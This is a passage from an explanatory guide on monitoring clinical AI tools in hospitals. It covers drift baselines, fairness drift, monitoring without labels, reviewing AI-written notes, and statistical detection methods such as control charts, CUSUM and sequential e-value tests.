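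A dashboard with only the hospital-wide median of 136 flags per true case would have made the model look as if it had collapsed, although the median was still only 22 in the original population. That population cannot have had more true cases than the whole hospital, so it supplied at most about 22/136, or 16%, of the flagged patients. At least five in six flags therefore came from the patients the hospital had added, and screening those patients took 136 or more flags per true case. (These bounds are approximate because the figures are medians of monthly values.) The jump came from a change in coverage, so it was not by itself a reason to retrain the model. The hospital needed to decide whether screening the added patients was worth the time, and Davis and colleagues thought it might still be, at least in some clinics.

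A measure also needs a baseline. The accuracy reported during a model's development is often a poor one, because live data arrive at different times and in different forms from research data. *DEPLOYR* (2023) reports that when Stanford researchers ran twelve models in shadow mode inside the live record system, performance differed from estimates made on past records. A hospital that compares live results with the accuracy reported during development may mistake this difference for drift.

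Using the first months of live operation as the baseline avoids that error but can hide an early fault. The sepsis tool that Kopanitsa followed lost calibration within its first six months of use, so a baseline taken from those months would have hidden the loss. A baseline that moves forward every year is even riskier. If PPV falls from 35% to 33%, then 31%, then 29%, each annual comparison shows a drop of only two points, although the total drop is six.

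It makes sense to show the validation result, results from a period in shadow mode and the recent trend on one chart. Run counts need a different baseline because the number of scans changes from year to year. Mayo bases its limits for them on counts from before the current calendar year. It takes its limits for image settings from the development data and widens them once a tool has proved adequate on new settings. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* (2026) recommends recording the baseline and alert thresholds before release.

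### Local and national monitoring

LACE+, Vanderbilt's readmission score, presents the opposite problem to VSAIL because the measure changed without an obvious explanation. Vanderbilt had calibrated the score to its own patients, but the monthly O:E ratio may have been falling in the year to March 2022, the last year Davis and colleagues studied.

Suppose the model predicts 100 readmissions in a quarter and 85 occur, for an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.85. The difference could be due to better care, an outdated model, or readmissions to other hospitals, which Vanderbilt's count did not include.

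Other hospitals' results help distinguish between these explanations. If every hospital using the same fixed model has a ratio near 0.85, Vanderbilt is doing no better than its peers, and the model needs to be updated for all of them. If the others remain near 1, something at Vanderbilt is different, and staff can investigate its care and records. This comparison is the reason to maintain benchmarking models nationally.

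A tool that guides treatment, such as a decision about surgery, should estimate the risk at the patient's own hospital. A model that is accurate on average nationally may overestimate risk in one city and underestimate it in another. Hospitals should therefore monitor such tools locally and, where the licence allows, recalibrate them. If a hospital uses one score both to compare performance and to guide treatment, it can keep a fixed version for comparison and a recalibrated version for decisions.

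Davis and colleagues suggest that hospitals too small to monitor a tool alone pool their data through the exchanges that already move records between hospitals. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* presents Assess-AI, a monitoring programme run by the American College of Radiology, as a support for local checks. Vanderbilt has made VAMOS open source and started a collaborative whose listed members include UCSF, OHSU and Mass General Brigham. Embi gives the example of a hospital with more Hispanic patients noticing a problem in a shared model before Vanderbilt could. Such exchange is still unusual, and Price observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that a hospital that finds a fault has no obvious way to share that finding widely.

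### How clinicians use the output

Even counting how often staff use a tool is difficult. Cook and colleagues tried four methods at Mayo, and each had a known error. Counting runs overstates use, because the software processes scans in advance whether or not anyone wants the result. Four of the tools have a viewer in which radiologists accept, reject or send back the output, but counting these responses misses radiologists who read the result without pressing a button. Counting orders can overstate or understate use, because an ordered tool won't run if the scan protocol is wrong, and the right protocol starts the tool even if nobody ordered it. Counting mentions in radiology reports misses tools that only sharpen or combine images. A dashboard that labels any one of these counts "use" will mislead its readers.

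A rise in use may not be good news either. Interactions with Mayo's body composition tool once jumped far above the usual range because one new user, who wanted the results of a kidney stone tool, was also clicking through the body composition results listed with them. Those clicks can put information into the patient's record, so the team changed its training materials.

The dashboard should show separate counts of alerts fired, opened, followed and overridden. Override rates are ambiguous without labels showing which alerts were correct. In the invented sepsis example, 35 of the 100 monthly alerts are correct. If staff follow 40 alerts, the override rate is 60%, whichever alerts they follow. If those 40 include 32 of the 35 correct alerts, staff are filtering out false alarms well. If staff choose the 40 at random, only about 14 will be correct, and nobody will have acted on the alerts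 for the other 21 patients with sepsis.

A low override rate can also be a bad sign. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's decision over contrary evidence. This bias leads to errors of commission, where a clinician accepts a wrong result, and errors of omission, where nobody notices that the tool has failed. To find either kind of error, reviewers need to check cases where the clinician and the tool agreed as well as those where they differed.

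Usage records can also show that clinicians are using a tool in the wrong setting. Susannah Rose of Vanderbilt gives a hypothetical case in an article from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). A model that predicts kidney function in very sick intensive care patients is visible in the record system, so clinicians start using it for outpatients. It could make those patients seem healthier than they are and delay their care. Accuracy measured only in intensive care would still look normal.

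### Effects on care

A tool can be accurate and widely used and still do no good, for instance if clinicians would have found the same patients without it. IHI's guidance includes checking whether readmissions or deaths fell after a tool was introduced, but says that linking predictions to later events takes more staff and money than most health systems have. Staffing, new drugs and the season also affect outcomes, so an improving trend on a dashboard is weak evidence that the tool caused the improvement.

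Faster measures are easier to collect but have the same weakness. When Mayo's artery tool worked, specialists finished an image in a median of 19 minutes, compared with 44 when it failed and they had to start from scratch. The tool may have saved less than the 25-minute difference, because it failed mostly on large, thin-slice images, which may take longer to outline by hand anyway. A fairer comparison would match images by size and scanner.

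Hospitals cannot rely on ordinary safety reports to fill this gap. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that most clinical AI tools are invisible to them. A patient whose sepsis alert never fired has no reason to know that an alert was possible. The feedback form on a dashboard therefore mainly serves clinicians, but it can still be very useful because they can report things that no chart would show. For example, users of a Mayo tool that aligns PET scans with CT or MRI told the team that it saved them a great deal of time and should handle more tracers (the radioactive substances used in PET).

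### Fairness drift

Fairness drift occurs when a tool's accuracy falls more in one group of patients than in another. A hospital-wide average can hide it, particularly when the affected group is small. In the main study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used data from 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured accuracy by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its calibration worsened across the whole population, which happened twice for mortality, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission.

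Fairness drift appeared in both the fixed and the updated models. Updating affected overall accuracy more than it affected the gaps between groups. During periods of fairness drift, it closed some gaps and widened others. If an update restores overall accuracy, a hospital therefore cannot assume it has done so for every group.

In an invented example, a model predicts 480 sepsis cases over a year in a large group of patients and 120 in a small one. The large group has 480 cases, as predicted, but the small group has 180. The overall observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 660/600, or 1.10, so the hospital raises every predicted risk by a tenth. This brings the overall ratio to exactly 1, but the large group's ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.91, and the small group's only improves from 1.50 to 1.36.

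Whether a dashboard reveals a gap between groups also depends on the measure it shows. At the start of the VA study, AUROC and the O:E ratio did not differ detectably between men and women, yet the readmission model's sensitivity was 14 percentage points lower in women. Part of this gap arose because everyone had the same threshold, and women had fewer readmissions, so fewer of them reached it. There are also several definitions of fairness. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in every group, and equalised odds requires the same specificity as well. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* (2025) calls the choice of definition a policy decision, since the trade-offs differ between uses such as critical-care triage and screening. It also cites an audit of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any fairness measure.

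The VA study was exploratory. Its models did not guide patient care, it ran many comparisons without a formal correction, and women made up only 7.6% of the 2013 operations, so the estimates for women were imprecise. A single hospital would have far more trouble measuring performance in small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients in the hypothetical hospital, it has about five sepsis cases a month, and one missed case lowers its measured sensitivity by about 20 percentage points. Quarterly or yearly figures with margins of error are less misleading than a monthly traffic-light rating.

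There is no agreed limit on how large a performance gap between groups can be before a tool should be switched off, and the VA study measured gaps without proposing one. The difficulty is partly ethical, because switching a tool off can harm the group it serves worse. If an alert finds 70% of sepsis cases in one group and 60% in another, switching it off makes the groups equal, but patients in the worse-served group may die without it. This reason for keeping a tool on doesn't apply when the tool allocates something scarce. If a score fills the 50 places in a care programme, patients it underrates lose their places to others and could be better off without the score. A reasonable first test is whether the tool still has a positive net benefit in the worse-served group, but this doesn't determine how much inequality to accept while the maker works on a repair.

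### A dashboard for a note writer

An AI tool that writes clinical notes needs all five layers, but its accuracy layer needs human readers or another model to grade the text. Studies of AI scribes have concentrated on efficiency and clinicians' experience, and *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) identifies output quality as the missing part. It describes a system for evaluating an AI agent inside the patient record that combines scoring against a written rubric, clinician feedback, technical monitoring, cost tracking, and controlled experiments that repeat the measurements after each fix.

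For a scribe, the running layer would show failed recordings, late drafts and the version of the underlying language model, which its supplier may change. The input and output layer would show audio quality, the language spoken, note length and empty sections. To measure accuracy, reviewers would compare a random sample of drafts with the recordings. They would count invented statements, omissions and errors separately, because an invented allergy, for example, needs a different fix from a missing one. They would also count how many of these mistakes could cause harm.

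The sample of notes has to be fairly large. If 2% of notes contain a dangerous error, a reviewer who reads 50 a month has a 36% chance of finding none. Reading 150 cuts that to about 5%. Automated graders can cover more notes, but the hospital must check their scores against human reviewers, or an error common to the grader and the model that wrote the notes will go unseen.

The natural measure of clinician use is whether doctors edit the drafts, but this is as ambiguous as an override. A doctor may sign a draft unchanged because it is excellent or because they haven't read it. The dashboard can distinguish these cases by showing the error rate among notes signed without edits and how long the doctor had each draft open. The top layer would include documentation time, burnout and errors that reached later care, such as a wrong dose copied from a note into a prescription. The dashboard would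 also break down all of these measures by language and accent, since a transcription fault may affect only some patients.

No standard set of measures exists yet. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a quick consensus process for choosing them, which the health system piloted on its own AI scribe with safety, equity and workflow as the priorities. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes organising monitoring by capability, because one language model can perform many tasks. A hospital whose scribe and discharge-letter tool share a model could then check summarising once across both, and if staff found a fault in one tool, they would check the other. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) has the developer track drift and system stability while the hospital checks safety in its own workflow. The hospital would then depend on the developer to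 disclose any model change, and its dashboard needs to show the date of the change so that staff can interpret a sudden rise in errors.

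## Monitoring when the true answer is late or missing

PPV, sensitivity and calibration all need labels, and a hospital often has none when a tool starts to fail. Some outcomes take months to become known. Conversation Connect, the cancer centre's tool, predicts death within 180 days, so at the start of July staff can fully check only the predictions it made up to early January. Some patients move away or go to another hospital, and their outcomes never reach the first hospital's records. Other labels depend on a test that doctors order for only some patients, or on a specialist taking time from other work to reread a scan.

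### What alerts alone leave unknown

Suppose the invented hospital tests patients for sepsis only after an alert. Staff learn that 35 of the month's 100 alerts are correct, so they know the PPV is 35%. They don't know how many of the other 900 patients have sepsis. Sensitivity is 70% (35/50) if 15 of them do and 37% (35/95) if 60 do, but the dashboard looks the same in both cases. Leaving the untested patients out of the calculation is worse, because every known case then has an alert and sensitivity comes out at 100%. Statisticians call this problem verification bias. The tool's output determines who gets tested, so the labels come from an unrepresentative group.

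Hospitals find some of the cases the tool misses, because patients who get sicker usually have the test anyway. But the share they find depends on how readily doctors order the test, so a change in ordering will change the measured sensitivity even if the tool stays the same.

The direct remedy is to check some patients who had no alert. If 15 of the 900 patients without an alert are missed cases, a random sample of 100 would include fewer than two of them on average, and there is about a 17% chance that it would include none. Reviewers find more by concentrating on patients just below the alert threshold. Suppose 200 of the 900 have predicted risks between 5% and 10%, and 12 of the 15 missed cases are among them. A review of 100 of those patients would find about six cases, each counted twice when estimating the total because only half the group was reviewed. Reviewers still need a smaller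 sample of the remaining 700, since a broken data feed could give very sick patients very low scores.

Reviews like this are slow, so researchers have looked for signals that need fewer labels or none.

### Watching inputs and outputs

To monitor inputs, staff choose a reference period and reduce each record or image from it to a short list of numbers. They do the same for recent patients and measure the distance between the two groups. The software raises an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would explain. Output monitoring applies the same comparison to the tool's predictions. Neither method needs labels, but both assume that a change in the data comes with a change in accuracy.

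Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested that assumption on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Their model classified X-rays for 14 findings. They compared its AUROC over time with three alarms, one based on the images, one on the model's outputs and one on both. The combined alarm detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while AUROC averaged over the findings barely changed.

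The model may still have been unsafe and the alarm correct. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so a model could keep ranking those findings well but have no way to report the new disease. The labels also came from software that extracted them from radiology reports, and that software could have become less accurate during the pandemic. Kore and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend monitoring inputs as well as accuracy, partly as a prompt to pay for new labels when the patients have changed.

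The alarms were also more sensitive to some changes than to others. When Kore and colleagues artificially altered the patient mix, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to set off the combined alarm, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65. With 4,000 images in each group, the alarm detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A large radiology department might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months.

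Output monitoring has sometimes picked up a real decline in performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. On images from another manufacturer's equipment, AUROC fell and the distribution of predicted probabilities shifted (P < 0.001). AUROC also fell on images from the emergency department, but the shift there was only borderline significant (P = 0.05).

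### Why input monitoring is not enough

Inputs can change without doing any harm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two public chest X-ray models. Each model turns an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and then calculates five outputs as Wh + b, where W is a fixed table of weights and b is a fixed list of constants. If a change δ to the list satisfies Wδ = 0, the outputs stay the same, because W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. Because there are only five outputs, the list can change in 1,019 of its 1,024 independent directions without affecting them.

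Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind. The monitor that watched the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, although no prediction had changed, and the monitor that watched the outputs raised none. They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or lowering the contrast. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. The shift in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, while the internal signals predicted this no better than assuming average harm every time. However, one of the internal signals ranked best for loss of AUROC. The algebra applies to any model with a final layer of this form, but the percentages may not carry over to a working hospital, because the changes were artificial and both models had fallen short of the AUROC that the study plan required.

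Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. Suppose the invented hospital adopts a narrower definition of sepsis, and 10 of the 35 patients with correct alerts no longer meet it. PPV drops from 35% to 25%. The tool is a fixed function of the patients' records, which haven't changed, so its predictions haven't changed either, and no statistic calculated from the inputs and outputs could reveal the drop. This is pure concept drift, but in practice concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs, as when doctors start ordering different tests, so an input monitor may catch it by luck.

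### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A hospital without labels can estimate a model's performance from its predicted risks, if those risks are accurate. Suppose the predicted risks add up to 30 for the 100 flagged patients and 20 for the other 900. The hospital would estimate a PPV of 30% and a sensitivity of 30/50, or 60%. If the outcome actually occurs in 35 flagged patients and 15 others, the true figures are 35% and 70%. The O:E ratio would not reveal the error. It would still be 1, because the model predicts 5 too few events among flagged patients and 5 too many among the others.

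This method can also miss a decline completely. Suppose flagged patients with sepsis have an average predicted risk of 32%, and flagged patients without it 29%. If sepsis becomes half as common and nothing else changes, the average predicted risk among flagged patients stays near 30%, and so does the estimated PPV, even though the true PPV falls to 21%.

Neural networks that read medical images also tend to be overconfident. Developers correct for this by adjusting the model's probabilities on labelled scans until its average confidence equals its measured accuracy, then applying the same adjustment to new, unlabelled scans. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the probabilities for each diagnosis separately, because models are often overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones.

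The tests covered 6,572 settings across six tasks, some with medical scans and some with everyday photographs. On classification tasks, the method's estimates were off by an average of 3 percentage points for plain accuracy, 16 for sensitivity and 24 for PPV, so a true PPV of 35% could easily be estimated as 11% or 59%. The method did better at estimating how well a model outlines organs and lesions, with average errors of 3 to 8 points in the Dice coefficient.

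Li and colleagues designed the method for new scanners and imaging protocols, and it works best if the patients and the meaning of the labels stay the same. They acknowledge that nobody can recover accuracy from unlabelled data without such assumptions. For more severe changes, they recommend checking a small labelled sample.

### Comparing the tool with other models

One way to monitor a tool is to compare its answer for each patient with the answers of other models. A Stanford team tested this in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025). They trained five models of different designs to detect bleeding in the skull, using 18,370 labelled public CT scans. They then ran the five alongside a commercial, FDA-cleared tool on 2,919 other scans and counted how many agreed with the tool on each scan. This approach, called an ensembled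 monitoring model, needs only the tool's final answer, so it works even if the maker discloses nothing about how the tool works.

| Tool's answer | Right, all five agree | Right, at least one disagrees | Wrong, at least one disagrees | Wrong, all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 632 | 151 | 39 | 21 |
| No bleed | 847 | 697 | 415 | 117 |

The tool was wrong on 592 scans, and on 138 of them all five models agreed with it. Unanimous agreement therefore hid nearly a quarter of its errors, including 117 missed bleeds. Most of the 138 scans showed very faint bleeding or something that looked very much like blood. The method relies on the other models making different mistakes from the tool, but on hard scans they often make the same ones. A radiologist who takes six matching answers as confirmation might look less carefully at these scans.

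Fang and colleagues also estimated the accuracy gains and false-alarm rates of warnings. If the tool reported a bleed, the system warned when two or fewer of the five models agreed. If it reported none, the system warned only when all five disagreed. Where 5% of patients have a bleed, warnings about reported bleeds improved accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Warnings about scans the tool had reported as clear improved it by only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. These gains assume that radiologists correct every error the system flags, but no radiologist used the warnings in practice.

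Fang and colleagues suggest that a fall in agreement from month to month might also reveal drift, but they tested single scans rather than a tool declining over time. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that the system performed differently across gender, age and racial groups. A hospital also needs a new set of labelled scans to train the models for each new use.

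### Extracting labels from radiology reports

Monitoring is easier in radiology than in sepsis care because a radiologist normally writes a report on every scan, whether or not the tool flagged it. A language model can read each report, record whether it mentions the finding the tool looks for, and compare the result with the tool's answer. This assumes that the language model reads the report correctly, that the radiologist was right, and that the radiologist was not simply following the tool.

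*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, covers 332,809 head CT scans from 37 US radiology practices. Aidoc's detection tool flagged 13,569 of them (4%) for bleeding. ChatGPT-4 Turbo extracted the findings from the radiology reports, and radiologists reviewed 200 randomly selected cases to establish the true answers. In those cases, ChatGPT was always right when it found a bleed in a report and right 98.8% of the time when it found none. The odds of a false positive from Aidoc's tool were about seven times higher on Philips scanners and almost four times higher when the image contained artifacts. A hospital could respond by, for instance, checking the settings on its Philips scanners.

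An error rate of 1.2% in a sample of 200 is only a few mistakes, so the true rate could be several times higher. Even a small error rate matters when the finding is rare. Suppose 400 of 10,000 scans show a bleed and the tool finds 380, a sensitivity of 95%. If the language model wrongly reads a bleed into 1% of the other 9,600 reports, it adds 96 false cases, and the tool will appear to have missed nearly all of them. Measured sensitivity then falls to about 380/496, or 77%. A check of 200 reports is too small to rule out a 1% error rate.

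The reports also contain errors. Radiologists working with Aidoc's tool had a sensitivity of 93.6%, so they missed about 6% of the bleeds. If the tool correctly flagged one of those, report-based monitoring would count that flag as a false alarm.

*Beyond FDA Clearance (2024)*, a study at Emory University, extracted labels for every scan that two commercial tools had read, 8,966 for blood clots in the lung and 14,637 for bleeding in the skull. Because the labels include scans the tools did not flag, they can be used to estimate sensitivity. *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring*, a study of 11,999 scans for lung clots that Aidoc presents on its website, saved work by having radiologists review only the scans on which the report and the tool disagreed. This method would not catch a clot that both the tool and the original radiologist missed.

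Report labels also measure something different from image labels. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labeled 650 chest X-rays without seeing the reports, and labeled the reports without seeing the X-rays. Of the findings positive on the images, 59% were negative in the reports. Of those positive in the reports, 40% were negative on the images. The radiologist who wrote the report knew the patient's history and the image readers did not, so these disagreements don't simply mean that one source is wrong.

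The models' measured accuracy depended on the source of the labels. For consolidation, a sign of fluid or infection in the lung, their average AUROC was 0.77 against image labels and 0.71 against report labels. A hospital that switched from image labels to report labels would see measured accuracy fall even if the tool had not changed.

### Having clinicians review a sample

A blind review of recent cases can detect concept drift, because the reviewers apply current definitions. The hospital draws a random sample that includes patients the tool did not flag, and hides the tool's answers from the reviewers. Two clinicians label each case, and a third settles disagreements. The accuracy of the result depends on whether the sample resembles current patients and whether the reviewers label the cases correctly.

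Kore and colleagues point out that a fixed sampling plan can go out of date. In a simplified version of their example, 8% of alerts are false for men and 20% for women, and reviewers check 90 men's alerts and 10 women's alerts every month. They find that 9.2% are false. If women later make up 90% of the patients with alerts, 18.8% of alerts will be false, but the same plan will still give 9.2%. Staff can use input monitoring to see when the sample needs to change.

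Experts also disagree with one another. In the study by Fytas and colleagues, the two image readers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 for fluid around the lung but only 0.15 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. For a finding like atelectasis, changing one reader could shift measured accuracy more than drift would.

### Reviewing generated text

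Drafts from an AI note-writing tool have no labels until a clinician compares them with the recordings or a second language model checks them against the transcripts.

How far a model agrees with clinicians depends on the task. In 2025, ChatGPT agreed almost perfectly with radiologists on whether a report mentioned a bleed. Finding mistakes in a report is harder. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) found that two language models, given no worked examples, failed to detect clinically important errors in radiology reports. Both models were over a year old when the study appeared, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a model's good score at extracting facts is little reason to trust it to find errors.

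As test material, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,480 reports with records of the corrections staff had made. These errors are more realistic than ones researchers plant, but correction records alone leave out the errors nobody noticed, which is another case of verification bias.

Like plain accuracy, the percentage of notes on which a model and a clinician agree can be high even if the model catches no errors. If 2% of notes contain a dangerous error, a model that approves every note agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). In this example, observed and chance agreement are both 98%, so kappa is zero.

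A hospital can still use an imperfect automated reviewer if clinicians measure its errors. Suppose it flags 6% of notes, and clinicians' checks show that it catches 70% of bad notes and approves 96% of good ones. The true share of bad notes is then

(0.06 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.96 − 1) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

This works only while the reviewer's own accuracy stays the same. Suppose the supplier updates the note writer, the share of bad notes doubles to 6%, and the reviewer catches only 35% of them because the errors are of a new kind. The reviewer will still flag about 6% of notes, and the dashboard will show no change. So clinicians need to keep reading some of the notes the reviewer approves, particularly after an update to either model. Before the update, only about one approved note in 100 was bad, so they would have to read several hundred to measure how many bad notes the reviewer was missing.

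## Telling a real decline from chance

Suppose the invented sepsis alert flags 30 of the month's 50 septic patients, when it normally flags about 35, so its measured sensitivity has fallen from 70% to 60%. Either the tool has got worse, or this month happened to bring more patients whose sepsis is hard to spot. If nothing has changed, the standard error of the monthly figure is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 percentage points. About 95% of monthly figures will then be within 13 points of 70%, so a fall to 60% is within the range expected from chance.

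### How many cases a hospital needs

The number of cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁ is approximately

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.645 if the hospital looks only for declines and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real decline (the test's power). For a fall from 70% to 60%, n is 136, or nearly three months of cases. A hospital a tenth the size has five cases a month and needs 27 months. The larger hospital would need just as long to check a patient group that makes up a tenth of its cases.

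This calculation assumes that the hospital knows the old sensitivity was exactly 70%. If it has to estimate that figure too, it needs about 280 cases from before the decline and 280 from after it, or 11 months of data in all.

A decline shows up sooner in some measures. A fall in PPV from 35% to 25% takes about 132 alerts to detect, and the tool raises 100 a month, so six weeks is enough. The O:E ratio varies more by chance than it appears to. The standard deviation of the monthly case count is √Σp(1 − p), where p is each patient's predicted risk. If septic patients average a predicted risk of 24% and the others 4%, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation is about 6 cases. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, the ratio will then vary between roughly 0.76 and 1.24. At the small hospital, the range is 0.24 to 1.76.

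Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one in a year. A dashboard that tests five measures in four patient groups every month runs 240 tests a year and, at the same 5% risk, averages 12 false alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For a single monthly test of the sepsis alert, the hospital would raise an alarm if the tool flagged 29 or fewer of 50 cases. That rule has a 44% chance of catching the fall to 60% in any one month. After correcting for twelve tests, the limit drops to 25 cases, and the chance of catching the fall drops to 10%. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a comparison of five common input monitors, found the same trade-off between avoiding false alarms and catching real changes. It also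 found that the population stability index, which compares histograms of old and new data, gave frequent false alarms on small batches and became much steadier above about 200 records.

### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories met this problem long before hospitals did. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend borrowing their tools, which separate common-cause variation (the ordinary scatter of a stable process) from special-cause variation (a sign that something has changed). A control chart plots a measure over time between two limits, usually three standard errors either side of its normal value:

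limits = p₀ ± 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For the sepsis alert, the limits for monthly sensitivity are 51% and 89%. A month falls below the lower limit by chance about once in 35 years. If a broken data feed cut sensitivity to 30%, the chart would almost certainly show it in the first month. But if sensitivity slipped to 60%, each month would have only a 10% chance of falling below the limit, and the chart would take ten months on average to show the decline.

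Schinkel and colleagues in Amsterdam followed a blood-culture model using a variant of the control chart that calculates its limits from the data. These limits are conventionally the average plus or minus 2.66 times the mean change from one month to the next, so noisy data widen them. The model's monthly AUROC varied so much that the chart would not have flagged a drop from 0.78 to 0.70 in a single month.

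Tighter control limits catch more real declines but also raise more false alarms. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes control charts for software that outlines organs before radiotherapy. The charts flagged 3.0% of the outlines, whereas chance alone would have flagged 4.6% if the data had followed a normal distribution. That flag rate is not evidence of a fault, but staff can use the flags to decide which outlines to check.

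A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, finds small lasting declines sooner because it adds up evidence across months. Surgeons' results are a common use. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the rule for a yes-or-no outcome, which for missed sepsis cases is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ)

where W is ln(θ₁/θ₀) for a missed case and ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) for a flagged one. θ₀ is the normal miss rate, here 30%, and θ₁ is the rate the hospital wants to detect, here 40%. Each missed case adds 0.29 to the total and each flagged case subtracts 0.15, but the total never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when it passes a limit, h.

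With h at 6, false alarms are about as rare as on the three-standard-error chart, but detecting the fall to 60% takes between four and five months on average instead of ten. The fall leaves five more septic patients unflagged each month, so the earlier alarm prevents about 28 from being missed. Lowering h to 3.5 cuts the detection time to about two and a half months but causes a false alarm roughly every three years.

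*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* compared the two charts on a simulated stream of 100 abdominal CT slices a day. In the second month, the share of images that did not belong rose from under 1% to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change, and its signal kept growing. The ordinary chart raised one slightly later, on day 34, but most of the following days fell back inside its limits, so a busy analyst could have dismissed that alarm as a blip.

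The CUSUM needs a known starting performance, but hospitals usually have only an estimate. Its alarm limit may also not work on patients other than those it was tuned on. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used a CUSUM to monitor gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients across 16 diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on the random set of patients than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one set failed on another.

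### Adaptive windows

Both charts compare new data with a fixed normal value. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) has no fixed value. It keeps a window of recent results, tries every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares their averages. *A survey on detecting healthcare concept drift in AI/ML models* describes the rule. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, the method discards old data, and the window grows again while results are stable. The usual threshold is

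θ = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ controls the sensitivity. *Driftage*, a software framework built on ADWIN, tunes δ separately for each data stream.

This threshold is conservative because it holds for any distribution. With δ at 5%, the invented hospital would need about 1,200 septic patients on each side of the cut before a 10-point drop in sensitivity counted as a change. At 50 septic patients a month, that is two years of data before the cut and two years after. ADWIN is much better suited to measures that every patient contributes to, such as prediction error, than to measures that depend on so few cases.

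### Tests that allow any number of looks

Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a hospital that checks calibration daily at the 5% level for a year will almost certainly get a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in systems that use one language model to grade another. A standard test, repeated after every observation without correction, gave false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous checking gave false alarms on about 3%.

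Such tests work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case by a factor, called an e-value, whose average is at most 1 if the tool is unchanged. For the sepsis alert, a suitable factor is 0.4/0.3 for a missed case and 0.6/0.7 for a flagged one. After t cases the stake is

Mₜ = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₜ

and Ville's inequality guarantees that, if nothing has changed, the probability that M *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the hospital raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. Staff can look after every patient for as long as the tool is in use, and the lifetime risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

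The logarithms of these factors are the CUSUM's weights. But the CUSUM can't fall below zero, so it can respond quickly whenever a decline starts, and it will eventually give a false alarm. The stake has no such limit and keeps shrinking while the tool works well. If sensitivity falls to 60% on the first day, an alarm takes about 133 cases. If it falls after a good year, the stake has typically shrunk to about two millionths, and an alarm takes about 700 cases, or 14 months. Farran's detector, PITMonitor, reduces this delay by dividing the stake among all the dates when a change could start, but later dates get smaller shares, so a late change still needs stronger evidence.

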